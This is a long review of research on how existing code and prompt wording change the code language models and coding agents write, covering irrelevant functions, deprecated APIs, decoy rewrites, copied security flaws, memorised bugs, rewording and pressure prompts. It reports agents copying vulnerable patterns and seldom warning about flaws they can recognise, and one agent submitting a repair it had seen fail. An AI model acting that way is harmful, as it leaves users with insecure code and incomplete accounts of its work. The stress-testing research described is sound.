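A request for code often includes existing code, such as the unfinished file in an editor or the files a coding agent opens. With early models, an unrelated function above the cursor could ruin the answer. Irrelevant code and odd styling affect newer models much less, but they readily copy code that does a similar job, including its security flaws.

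### The first systematic test

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, took their hypotheses from psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown that people's errors of judgement follow patterns. To test each hypothesis, Jones and Steinhardt changed a prompt without changing the task much and measured how far accuracy fell. Then they checked whether the wrong programs contained the error they had predicted. This check matters because almost any change to a prompt can lower accuracy, but few would produce one specific mistake.

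The researchers tested CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, and a version of the 2021 Codex model, both of which continue a partial program. Each model always produced its most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the results.

The first experiment put an irrelevant function above the one the model had to write:

```python
def add(x, y):
    """Return the sum of x and y."""
    pass

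def join_all(strings):
    """Join all the strings in a list."""
```

The irrelevant function combined the description of a random HumanEval problem with a single line of code that didn't solve it. Jones and Steinhardt tried five such lines:

| Line in the irrelevant function | Codex accuracy | CodeGen accuracy | Codex programs that repeat the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant function | 32.9% | 25.6% | – |
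| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 1.5% | 91.7% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 2.1% | 92.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 4.2% | 92.7% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 3.6% | 65.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 11.0% | 62.2% |

With the original prompts, Codex wrote these lines only 4.5% of the time on average. The comparison prompt had no extra function, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how much a correct extra function would have lowered it. But the repeated lines show that the function's content mattered.

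Programmers often sketch a file by writing several empty functions in a row, each containing only `pass`. A model trained to continue files will learn this pattern, so the most likely continuation here was not the one the user wanted. Jones and Steinhardt suggest the same explanation.

In the second experiment, the extra function was a spoiled solution to the same problem. It began with correct lines and ended with wrong ones. The prompt then repeated the task, usually with the first few correct lines already in place:

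```python
def common(l1, l2):
    """Return the sorted elements that two lists share."""
    ret = set()
    for var in [l1, l2]:
        print(var)

def common(l1, l2):
    """Return the sorted elements that two lists share."""
    ret = set()
```

Accuracy fell for both models. When the prompt supplied at least one correct line, 32% to 61% of Codex's programs contained the `for var in` loop, and 26% to 44% contained the `print` call. Codex often blended the spoiled function with a real solution rather than copying it whole. In a variant where the spoiled function ended with `return tmp`, that line appeared in 26% to 46% of Codex's programs, but only 7% to 12% were exact copies of the function. Between 3% and 11% of all Codex's programs used the loop and were still correct, so the spoiled function had changed only their style.

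The other two experiments changed the request without adding code. One reversed the order of two operations. Codex was right 50% of the time when it had to apply an operation to each number before combining the results, as in a sum of squares, but only 17% of the time when it had to combine the numbers first, as in the square of a sum. Where the reversal caused errors, 75% of the programs used the more usual order. Jones and Steinhardt assumed that this order is more common on GitHub but didn't count. The experiment covered only twelve combinations of operations, so the percentages are rough.

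In the last experiment, the function's name contradicted its description. One prompt asked for a function called `product_plus_2` that sums its inputs. The experiment used only tasks that Codex had solved without the misleading name, 90 in all. With the name, Codex solved 4.4% to 4.6% of them, depending on where the name appeared, and in 52% to 80% of cases it wrote the function that the name described. Scoring these programs as wrong is reasonable, since the description is more explicit than the name, but a programmer who received this request would suspect a typo in the name or the description and ask.

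Jones and Steinhardt then looked for errors that would be hard to undo. They asked Codex for a program that deletes every file importing all of several named packages. The right program joins its conditions with `and`:

```python
if "import plotly" in text and "import scipy" in text:   # as requested
if "import plotly" in text or "import scipy" in text:    # deletes too much
```

Codex wrote correct code for 90% of prompts that named one or two packages. For at least 80% of prompts that named three or more, it wrote code that would delete the wrong files. The faulty programs checked for any one of the packages, or only for the first. In a pass rate, this error would count the same as a harmless crash.

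Nobody seems to have rerun these experiments on current models. The closest recent result on misleading names is about describing code, not writing it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests how a model describes a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max` and then adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 5, it returns numbers from 5 up to 15, although the names suggest a range of 5 to 10. The model got the range wrong about 87% of the time. A comment explaining the calculation reduced this only to 73%, and a request to look for bugs reduced it to 43%. This is only one function, but it shows that a misleading name can still cause a model to misread code it has in view.

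### Old code leads to outdated functions

Many real files contain outdated code, though few contain deliberately spoiled solutions. Such code may call a deprecated API, a library function that its maintainers have replaced and marked for removal. For example, PyTorch has twice renamed its function for finding the best approximate (least-squares) solution to a set of equations. `torch.gels` became `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021.

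Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries: NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers. They searched public repositories for functions that called the old version or the new one, and found 9,022 outdated functions and 19,103 current ones. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. This table gives the share of calls that used the deprecated version:

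| Model | In outdated functions | In current functions |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350m | 77.7% | 9.0% |
| CodeGen-2b | 89.6% | 11.3% |
| CodeGen-6b | 90.0% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-1.3b | 69.7% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2-3b | 79.4% | 17.0% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 86.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% |

The percentages leave out completions that called neither the old version nor its replacement, which were the large majority. GPT-3.5 used one of the two in only 11.9% of the outdated functions. It therefore wrote a deprecated call in about 10% of all the outdated functions, compared with about 2.5% of the current ones, which is still a large difference.

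The comparison also doesn't use paired prompts. Different programmers wrote the outdated and current functions, often for different purposes, and the two groups shared only about a quarter of their variable and function names. Since the code was public, some of these functions may have been in the training data, and the models may have reproduced the original line. Whether or not they did, the surrounding code determined which version they wrote. Wang, Huang and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the probabilities that the six open models assigned to each version. On average, the models gave the deprecated version a higher probability in outdated functions and the replacement a higher one in current functions.

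Deprecated versions made up about 50% to 70% of the relevant calls for PyTorch, but around 20% or less for NumPy and scikit-learn. The paper attributes this to many PyTorch functions having moved, as `torch.lstsq` did, so that the code around them looks the same before and after the change. The evidence for this is mixed. Transformers had the most similar contexts and some of the highest rates, but seaborn had the least similar contexts and still reached 20% to 60%.

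The team tried two fixes, both of which need a list of old functions and their replacements. The first replaces a function's old name with the new one while the model is writing, then lets the model finish the line. It produced a call to the right function in 85% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the model, but only 31% to 48% of the finished lines matched what the original programmer had written. The mismatches were often due to wrong arguments or return values. This method requires control over the model's token-by-token output, which OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 did not offer.

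The second fix adds a code comment that marks the function as deprecated and gives its replacement. It worked in 97% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 96% for CodeLlama-7b, but in only 26% for the smallest CodeGen model. All seven models are now old, so these rates are not reliable estimates for today's assistants. Lin and colleagues later found that a similar note in the prompt helped with whole libraries.

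A deprecated call is sometimes correct. If a project has to run on PyTorch 1.8, which doesn't have `torch.linalg.lstsq`, the older function is the right one. The surrounding code can be good evidence of which version the project uses, and a model that ignored it would sometimes write a program that crashes.

### Rewriting a repository without changing what it does

An outdated call gives the model something specific to copy. To test whether the style of the surrounding code matters on its own, researchers have to rewrite that code without changing its behaviour or offering a wrong answer. *ReCode* (2022) did this with short functions, and *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did it with whole repositories and coding agents.

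They wrote software that applies 14 kinds of rewrite. Some are changes a programmer might make, such as swapping the two branches of a condition:

```python
if ready:            # original
    start()
else:
    wait()

if not ready:        # rewritten
    wait()
else:
    start()
```

Other changes would look odd to any reader, such as splitting a piece of text in two or adding code that never runs. Two of them add decoys. For example, if the bug report mentions the message "session expired", the software may add an unused variable containing those words, so that an agent searching for the message also finds useless code.

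Each altered repository received three randomly chosen kinds of rewrite. The software applied them to the files that the correct repair would change and to a random selection of the others. The rewrites targeted about 7% of source lines in a typical repository. To check that behaviour stayed the same, the team applied every kind of rewrite to three large projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test changed its result. They also ran each task's own tests on every altered repository before giving it to an agent.

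The tasks were 54 real software issues, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. The team combined four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) with two scaffolds (the software that runs a model as an agent), mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, which has more features. Every combination attempted each task 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 altered versions, making 17,280 runs.

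The share of solved tasks fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Six of the drops were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The largest was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, but most were much smaller. Across the four models, the average drop on SWE-bench Verified was 1.3 points with mini-SWE agent and 1.7 with OpenCode. On Pro, it was 1.9 and 3.7 points, respectively.

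Costs rose more consistently than failures. Even among solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified, every combination cost more, by up to 23%, although the number of steps rose by at most 10%. This is probably partly because the added code made files longer, so the agent had more to read at each step.

No model was the most robust in every setting. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most with OpenCode (5.2 points). Opus lost 1.8 points with mini-SWE agent on Verified and 6.7 on Pro, but lost the least of the four models with OpenCode on Pro. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and task, not on the model alone.

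That may be right, but chance could also reorder such a ranking. Each drop compares two groups of 520 or 560 runs, and its standard error could be as high as about 2 points. Differences of a point or two between models could therefore be due to chance, though Qwen's 5-point difference between scaffolds is suggestive. The evidence from single tasks is weaker still, since only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold showed a clear change, and chance alone could produce that many.

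The team also read 20 of the agents' records to see what had gone wrong. In one, Opus searched for a keyword from the bug report and was misled by the decoys. In another, Kimi's repair failed a test on a line that contained a split piece of text. Kimi attributed the failure to the split and submitted its faulty repair. MiniMax found in the project's history that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and undid that change before finishing. When agents restore the original code, the measured effect is smaller than it would be in a project where the strange code had always been there.

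The rewrites were random, so deliberately choosing the most confusing ones could lower scores more. The experiment also covers only Python, and none of the four models is among the newest. Still, a drop of a few points is much smaller than the collapse that a single `pass` caused in 2022. The age of the models isn't the only difference between the two experiments, since a coding agent can test its work and a swapped `if` statement doesn't suggest a wrong solution.

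### Copying a neighbour's security flaws

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested what happens when the nearby code does suggest a wrong solution. Suppose a project already contains the first of these functions and a user asks for the second:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("reports/" + name).read()

def read_invoice(name):
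    ...
```

The first function works, but a visitor who enters `../passwords.txt` as the name gets a file from outside the folder. If an agent follows the same pattern for invoices, the new code has the same vulnerability.

The team built two sets of tasks that kept the request the same and varied only the security of the existing code. The more realistic set used five open-source projects in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write beyond the memory set aside for its data. The researchers removed a piece of code where such a flaw had once occurred, and the agent had to write the missing code from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. An answer counted as secure if the project still compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer crashed it.

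Each agent attempted these 20 tasks five times in each version of the project. All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% secure answers to 42%. The smallest drop was 25 percentage points, and the average was 35.4. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem also affects newer models.

These tasks show what agents do when they have an example they might copy, but they don't show how often that happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose places with a known history of flaws and similar code nearby. The researchers also didn't test whether the new code did more than compile, so an answer that left out the dangerous operation could count as secure. That would apply to both versions of a project, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

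The second set used 96 web backends from the AutoBaxBuilder project, covering 24 applications in four frameworks. Neighbouring folders held up to five finished applications, which the agent didn't need and the prompt didn't mention. Compared with an empty project, insecure applications in those folders lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure. The average drop across three agents was 3.4 percentage points. Secure applications raised the share by an average of 4.4 points.

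The 3.4 points amount to about ten programs out of 288 per agent, a difference that chance could explain for any single agent. The direct comparison of secure with insecure neighbours gives firmer evidence. The gap there averaged 7.8 points and was 12.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the C and C++ projects because agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task.

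The agents reproduced insecure patterns that fitted the program they were writing, but insecure code nearby did not make their work less secure in general. When the neighbouring applications had only kinds of flaw that couldn't occur in the new program, security changed slightly, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. These are the gaps in the C and C++ projects:

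| Instruction added to the prompt | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings, across five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

When reminded about good practice, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time if the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% of the time if it was insecure. In the web projects, warning the agents about bugs in existing code reduced both the harm from insecure surrounding code and the benefit from secure surrounding code, compared with telling them to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on the existing code without getting better at telling which parts were safe.

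The team asked three of the agents whether their insecure answers contained any bugs, and on average the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited a similarly flawed part of the project in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of what caused an answer, but these agree with the comparison of the two project versions. When not asked about bugs, the agents rarely mentioned the flaw. The final message warned of it in 11.8% of insecure answers from Opus 5.5, 5.9% from Opus 5, and none from the other three agents.

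Sun and colleagues worry that the effect could build on itself, since every copied flaw becomes another example for the next agent. Their experiment tests only one step of that process. In a real project, reviewers and security tools may remove some flaws before another agent copies them.

### Code that never runs, and bugs from memory

Programmers often disable lines of code by turning them into comments, and these can still serve as examples for the model. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 Python files with a known defect, removed the defective lines, and put them back as comments near the gap. They then had two code editors, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried eleven positions for the comment and used a static analyser to check whether the original defect had returned.

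Even without the comment, the defect returned in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files, depending on the editor and model. With the comment, the number rose by 21% to 25% on average. The paper's headline figure of 58% is the largest relative increase, from 416 of the 1,000 files to 658, for Claude in Copilot when the comment came three lines after the gap.

As a control, the team inserted comments of the same length that contained harmless code. These led to fewer defects than the comments with faulty code, so the content of the comments mattered, not just their presence. In Cursor, though, even the harmless comments changed the number of defects somewhat, so part of the increase there may be a reaction to any added text.

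Even when the second half of the faulty comment was deleted, the editors reproduced the defect more often than with no comment, so they were completing a pattern and not only copying text. Labels marking the lines as vulnerable made little difference, and an instruction not to refer to commented-out code reduced the defects by at most 22%. The models date from 2024. Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security flaws, and many of the others concerned maintainability.

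A model can reproduce a known bug that isn't in its prompt, so a repeated bug doesn't prove that the model copied it from there. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the beginning of Java files that had once contained a bug, stopping just before the faulty line. Of the 184 buggy lines that GPT-4o wrote, 152 (83%) were identical to the historical bug. For the other six models, the share ranged from 15% to 51%. They conclude that the models had memorised the faulty versions from public repositories.

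Memorization may account for much of the baseline in any experiment that uses public code, including the deprecated-API study and *Comment Traps*. This is less of a problem for the comparison by Sun and colleagues. A model may have memorized the original C project, but it fills the same gap in both versions, so memorization alone can't explain why its answer becomes less secure when the code elsewhere changes.

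### When matching the surrounding code is what the user wants

Users usually want new code to follow a file's layout, naming and idioms. If every loop in a file iterates over items directly, a new loop that uses indices behaves the same but makes the file harder to read. *Style2Code* (2025) notes that inconsistent formatting distracts reviewers from the logic and can cause merge conflicts.

Models can pick up a coding style from an example in the prompt. *code_transformed* (2025) compared solutions to programming problems written with and without a human solution in the prompt. The models' code differed substantially in style from human code when they saw no solution, but they imitated the human style effectively when they saw one, though some did so better than others. Because the human solution also contained the answer to the problem, the comparison shows that models can imitate a style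 but doesn't test how well they transfer it to a new task.

Agents in real projects don't adopt every local habit. One example is their use of mocks, which are stand-ins, such as a fake payment service, that let a test run without the real component. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks more often than other contributors to the same repositories (36% versus 28%). Some projects therefore write their preferences down. The AGENTS.md file of Apache Superset, a tool for charts and dashboards, specifies which kind of mock to use for which kind of code.

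An agent also can't match code it hasn't read. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through a series of requests in the same repository. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing code for the first request but only 35.4% for the fifth. A project that already has a function for formatting dates may end up with a second, differently written one because the agent never opened the file containing the first.

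Sometimes users also want new code to match the old code's behaviour. Suppose a project computes every standard deviation with NumPy's default formula. If an agent adds a new column to a report using the pandas default, the report will mix two formulas, and readers will compare numbers that aren't comparable. The user didn't specify a formula, but the existing code determines which one to use, just as a project's existing stack can determine which tools an agent recommends.

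Existing code is a good guide when it reflects a decision that still holds. The choice of formula is probably such a decision, and so is using an old function in a project that must run on an old version of PyTorch. A missing security check usually doesn't reflect one, and neither do lines that somebody commented out because they didn't work.

A function may lack a length check because its author forgot it or because another part of the program has already checked the length, and the function's code doesn't always show which. In the second case the original is safe, but a copy becomes a security flaw if other code calls it with unchecked data. To copy the pattern safely, an agent would also have to read the code that calls the original.

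## Does rewording the same request change the code?

Rewording a request often changes the code a model writes, but it has much less effect on how many of the programs work. The risk to correctness is greatest when the new wording changes the information in the request. "Compute the standard deviation of these numbers" and "work out the standard deviation of this list" mean the same thing, but "measure how spread out these numbers are" could also mean finding the range, the gap between the largest and smallest number. A program that returns the range would be a reasonable answer to the third request but wrong for the first two.

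### Early results

In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023), Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues asked GitHub Copilot to write 892 methods (functions that belong to a class) from open-source Java projects. They took each method's description from the project's documentation and paraphrased it by hand. Half of the paraphrases changed more than 70% of the words.

Copilot wrote different code for 408 of the 892 paraphrases (46%), but the number of methods that passed their tests was similar, at 112 with the original descriptions and 122 with the paraphrases. Ninety-eight methods passed with both, 14 only with the original and 24 only with the paraphrase, so a developer who tried only one wording would have missed some working code. An exact McNemar's test on the 14 and 24 gives a p-value of about 0.14, so there is no good evidence that either set of descriptions was better.

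Smaller changes could also cause errors in models of that period. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, listed 25 ways in which the wording of a request might vary and kept the 18 that most of the 52 people in their survey considered realistic. Applying these to HumanEval and MBPP lowered the performance of six open models by 4.8% to 6.1% on average and by 21.2% at most. In one task, the model StarCoder had to count the distinct characters in a text, ignoring case. Repeating the word "it" in the description changed its answer:

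```python
return len(set(string.lower()))   # original description
return len(set(string))           # with "it" repeated
```

For "xyzXYZ" the first line returns 3 and the second returns 6. The prompt contained this very example, with 3 as the correct result.

### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases in rising doses

Paleyes and colleagues measured how the code changes as the wording moves further from the original. They replaced a growing share of the characters with characters from neighbouring keys, or of the words with synonyms from a dictionary. They also had a Gemini model write paraphrases at three distances from the original. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every prompt five times at temperature 0.

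TSED, the similarity score for syntax trees, measured how close the programs stayed to the originals. With typos, similarity fell steeply until about 60% of the characters were wrong, then levelled off at around 0.3. Synonyms lowered it less. Most of the drop came from replacing the first 10% of words, after which similarity declined slowly. It ended just below 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and never dropped below 0.6 for Gemini. Paraphrases followed a similar pattern.

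The lower typo rates matter most in practice because few people mistype 60% of their characters, but even these rates are fairly high. If 10% of characters are wrong, about four in ten five-letter words contain a typo (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

How much the code changed depended heavily on the kind of task. It changed least on 20 old exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems. On 20 LeetCode exercises from March 2025, similarity fell below 0.5 only after more than half of the prompt had changed. On 22 open-ended tasks that the team wrote, it fell below 0.5 after only 10% of the prompt had changed. Part of that difference is sampling noise, since similarity on these tasks was only about 0.7 even when the prompt was unchanged.

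Paleyes and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the old exercises in training and could recognise them from a garbled description. That is plausible, but their own tasks are also more open-ended. A request for a small game allows many more designs than a request to sort a list, so a small change in wording can lead to a different program even if neither task is familiar.

Without functional tests, the results can't show how many of the changed programs were wrong. Some of the changes may have been appropriate, because a dictionary synonym isn't always a technical synonym. For example, "string", the programmer's word for a piece of text, could become "twine".

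### Wrong words or missing information?

Beginners often use the wrong terms and leave out details when they write prompts. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these makes the prompts fail. They analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a function's name and a few tests, described the function in English, and could try again if the model's code failed.

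To isolate the effect of vocabulary, the researchers marked every reference to 12 programming concepts in 953 of the prompts. They then changed one term at a time, for example replacing "integers" with "whole numbers" in "convert the input into integers". They tested 65 substitutions on three language models, calculated each pass rate from 200 programs, and analysed the results with mixed-effects models.

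Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one brought no reliable improvement for any concept. Some substitutions in the other direction did harm, mostly to the smaller models:

| Model | Substitutions that reliably lowered the pass rate | Substitutions that reliably raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 of 65 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 of 65 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 65 | 0 |

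If no substitution had any effect, about three of 65 tests would still cross the 5% threshold by chance. But the four that harmed GPT-4o mini also harmed both Llama models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They replaced "string" with "set of characters", "list" with "set", and "return" with "print" or "display". To a programmer, these can be different requests. A Python set discards duplicates and a list keeps them:

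```python
len([2, 2, 5])   # a list: 3
len({2, 2, 5})   # a set: 2
```

Replacing "return" with "print" in a request changes the task, because a function that only prints its result doesn't return it to the code that called it. A model that followed the new wording literally would therefore write the wrong program for the original task.

To study missing information, experienced teachers listed the "clues" that a prompt for each task should contain, such as what the inputs are and what to do with them. One task was to total a grocery bill with sales tax. A student described the calculation correctly but didn't mention rounding. The resulting code was a reasonable answer to that request, but it failed because the test bill came to 15.4401 and the test required 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the new code passed.

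Lucchetti and colleagues then compared students' final prompts that contained every clue with those that lacked at least one:

| Model | Success with all clues | Success with a clue missing |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (used by the students) | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

The gap is large for every model, but this part of the study was observational. Students who forgot a clue may have written weaker prompts in other ways too. The teachers also based the lists partly on what successful prompts contained, which would inflate the link between clues and success. In the first row, students often stopped at their final prompt because its code had just passed, so some of those passes were lucky. The vocabulary experiment has none of these problems, and it found that better terms helped little.

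Many students responded to a failure by rephrasing. Some series of attempts looped back to a wrong result the student had already seen. Only 30% of these series succeeded, compared with 72% of the others. About two thirds of the edits in these loops neither added nor removed a clue. Of the 44 attempts that broke out of a loop, 13 used a new clue, 20 added detail to an existing one, and only 7 made a trivial edit.

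Wording occasionally caused a failure even when every clue was present. One prompt asked for the total mass of the planets in a table and said to include an entry "if the key is a planet". The function's input also happened to be called `planets`, and the model wrote this:

```python
for key in planets:
    if key in planets:
```

The condition is always true, so the program would include every entry, even those that aren't planets. A different word in the request, or a different name for the input, could have prevented the error.

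### Vague wording in short and long descriptions

The vaguer rewrites in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* had very different effects on its two benchmarks. These are the average changes in pass@1 across ten models:

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |

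Typographical noise had little effect on either benchmark.

A HumanEval task is usually a function name, a sentence or two, and perhaps an example. In one rewrite, the function `intersperse` became `place_between`, and the "delimiter" to insert between numbers became a "filler". LiveCodeBench tasks have a longer description, limits on the input, the input and output formats, and several worked examples. If one sentence becomes vague, the model can often recover its meaning from the rest.

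Function names carry some of the information in a request. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 95.7% of the HumanEval tasks with the original prompts and about the same share, 96.3%, with reworded descriptions and the original function names. It solved 89.0% when the function names changed too. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, lost more from the new descriptions (5.4 points) than from the new names (another 1.9 points).

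The paper attributes the contrast between the benchmarks to the richer descriptions in LiveCodeBench. But a model that already solves nearly everything has little room to improve, and this also affects the averages. The published figures for Claude Sonnet 4 under vaguer wording work out as follows:

| Claude Sonnet 4 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Solved tasks that then failed | 12 of 157 (8%) | 64 of 539 (12%) |
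| Failed tasks that it then solved | 1 of 7 | 52 of 516 (10%) |

Vaguer wording broke a larger share of Sonnet's solutions on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval. The average score on LiveCodeBench barely moved because Sonnet had also failed hundreds of tasks with the original wording, so newly solved tasks could offset the solutions that broke. LiveCodeBench's richer descriptions therefore didn't make Sonnet's individual answers more stable.

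That explanation doesn't fit weaker models. CodeLlama-7B failed 103 HumanEval tasks with the original wording, so it had plenty of room to improve. With vaguer wording, it solved 11 of those tasks but failed 24 of the 61 it had solved before. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 18 tasks and lost 17. The longer descriptions may well have helped CodeLlama.

### Why vaguer wording might turn wrong code right

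The researchers examined all 52 LiveCodeBench tasks on which vaguer wording turned a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B into a right one, and assigned each a likely cause:

| Likely cause of the improvement | Tasks |
|---|---|
| New variable names | 14 |
| More general nouns, such as "network" for "graph" | 14 |
| New function name | 7 |
| Less specific description of the algorithm | 5 |
| New description of the input format | 5 |
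| Clearer wording of a limit | 4 |
| No clear cause | 3 |

They believe that particular names and nouns in the original prompts often led the model to reproduce a memorised solution that didn't fit the task. In one of their examples, a traveller has money in several countries' currencies and can exchange a fixed amount of each country's currency for a fixed amount of the next country's, as often as the money allows. The program has to find the largest possible amount in the last currency.

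Suppose the traveller has 4, 1 and 0 units of three currencies. Two units of the first buy one of the second, and three units of the second buy two of the third. The traveller should first exchange the 4 units for 2 of the second currency, making 3 in total, and then exchange those 3 for 2 of the third.

With the original wording, the model processed the currencies from last to first:

```python
for i in range(n - 2, -1, -1):
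    pay, gain = rates[i]
    times = money[i] // pay
    money[i] -= times * pay
    money[i + 1] += times * gain
```

In the example, this program checks the second currency while there is still only 1 unit, too little to exchange. It then exchanges the first currency, but never returns to the second, so it reports 0. The vaguer prompt replaced "countries" with "entities", "currency" with "resource", and "pay" and "gain" with "give up" and "acquire". The model now worked from first to last, which in this simplified version requires changing only the loop:

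```python
for i in range(n - 1):
```

This program reports 2, the correct answer. The researchers suggest that the word "currency" evokes financial calculations that work backwards, while "resource" does not.

That explanation is a guess, because several words changed at once and nobody tried changing "currency" alone. The same kind of rewrite made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fail 35 tasks it had solved before, and the researchers didn't examine those failures. Since the study had no neutral edits for comparison, any change in wording might have led the model to write a different loop.

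### Flattery, favours and threats

People also add things to a request that have nothing to do with the program. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, took seven tactics from research on how people persuade colleagues and wrote a prompt for each:

| Tactic | What the prompt added on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Passing the tests proves the solution reliable and saves debugging |
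| Exchange | The user will credit the model and keep its solution as a reference |
| Inspirational appeal | An elegant solution will encourage new programmers |
| Ingratiation | The user admires the model's skill and past work |
| Personal appeal | The user is asking a friend for a favour |
| Legitimating | The task follows official policy and a formal agreement |
| Pressure | The user will be watching, and poor work will have consequences |

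The study also included a second version of the pressure prompt, which said the user would review the work afterwards, and a neutral prompt that only asked for a solution. Five open-weight models answered all nine versions, producing about 123,000 programs for LiveCodeBench and 57,000 repairs for SWE-bench Verified. Four of the models answered each prompt three times and the fifth answered once. The significance tests used only each model's first answer to each prompt, or about 47,000 programs and 22,000 repairs before exclusions.

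On LiveCodeBench, both pressure prompts led to significantly fewer correct programs than the neutral prompt (p = 0.002 and p = 0.03). The other six tactics made no significant difference. They also lengthened the prompt by several sentences, so length alone probably doesn't explain the effect of pressure. The paper doesn't report pass rates for each tactic, but its largest effect size for correctness is small by convention (Cohen's d = 0.25).

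The pressure prompts also increased the number of low-severity warnings from Bandit, a static analyser for security flaws in Python. These warnings do not necessarily mean that the code is dangerous, since Bandit gives one for every `assert` statement, which is usually harmless in a solution to a competition problem. Programs had fewer comments when the prompt applied pressure or offered an exchange, and slightly more when it cited official policy.

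On SWE-bench Verified, no tactic had a significant effect on correctness or security warnings, though pressure led to longer code. These results aren't strong evidence that wording doesn't matter in real projects, because the benchmark was less able to detect an effect. Its measurements varied by an average of 27% between runs, compared with 1% on LiveCodeBench. Many answers also failed before their correctness could be tested. Only 28% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, were valid Python.

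The choice of model mattered far more than the tactic. Deaconu and colleagues report partial eta squared, which indicates how much of the variation a factor accounts for once the others are set aside. For correctness on SWE-bench, it was 0.11 for the model, while the tactic had no significant effect. On LiveCodeBench, it was only 0.015 for the tactic. A large gap between the models is unsurprising because they differed widely in size and ability.

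The paper recommends avoiding coercive or urgent language, but its evidence covers only coercion, since neither pressure prompt mentions a deadline. The two prompts also share most of their sentences, so they are closer to one test of a particular threat than to two independent tests of pressure.

The paper illustrates the effect with two programs by Llama 3.1 that are supposed to split a text into dictionary words with as few letters left over as possible. It presents the program from the neutral prompt as correct and the one written under pressure as wrong. As printed, both are wrong:

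| Text | Dictionary | Correct answer | Neutral prompt | Pressure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ab` | `ab` | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| `xyab` | `xya`, `ab` | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the best split is `xya` with `b` left over. The neutral program uses the word `ab` because the text ends in it, and never tries leaving the last letter out. This doesn't affect the statistics, which come from the benchmark's tests, but the example is poor evidence that pressure damaged the reasoning.

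Results for more recent models are harder to interpret. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested coding agents with a simulated user who was either neutral or an "expert nitpicker". With the nitpicker, the share of solved tasks fell from 29.3% to 22.7% for Opus 4.8 and from 29.3% to 25.3% for GPT 5.5, but rose from 13.3% to 14.7% for Kimi K2.6. The percentages are consistent with 75 attempts per model. If so, the largest drop is five attempts. The nitpicker also nearly doubled the number of exchanges with Opus and GPT, so the two conditions differed in much more than the user's tone.

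### More rules in the system prompt

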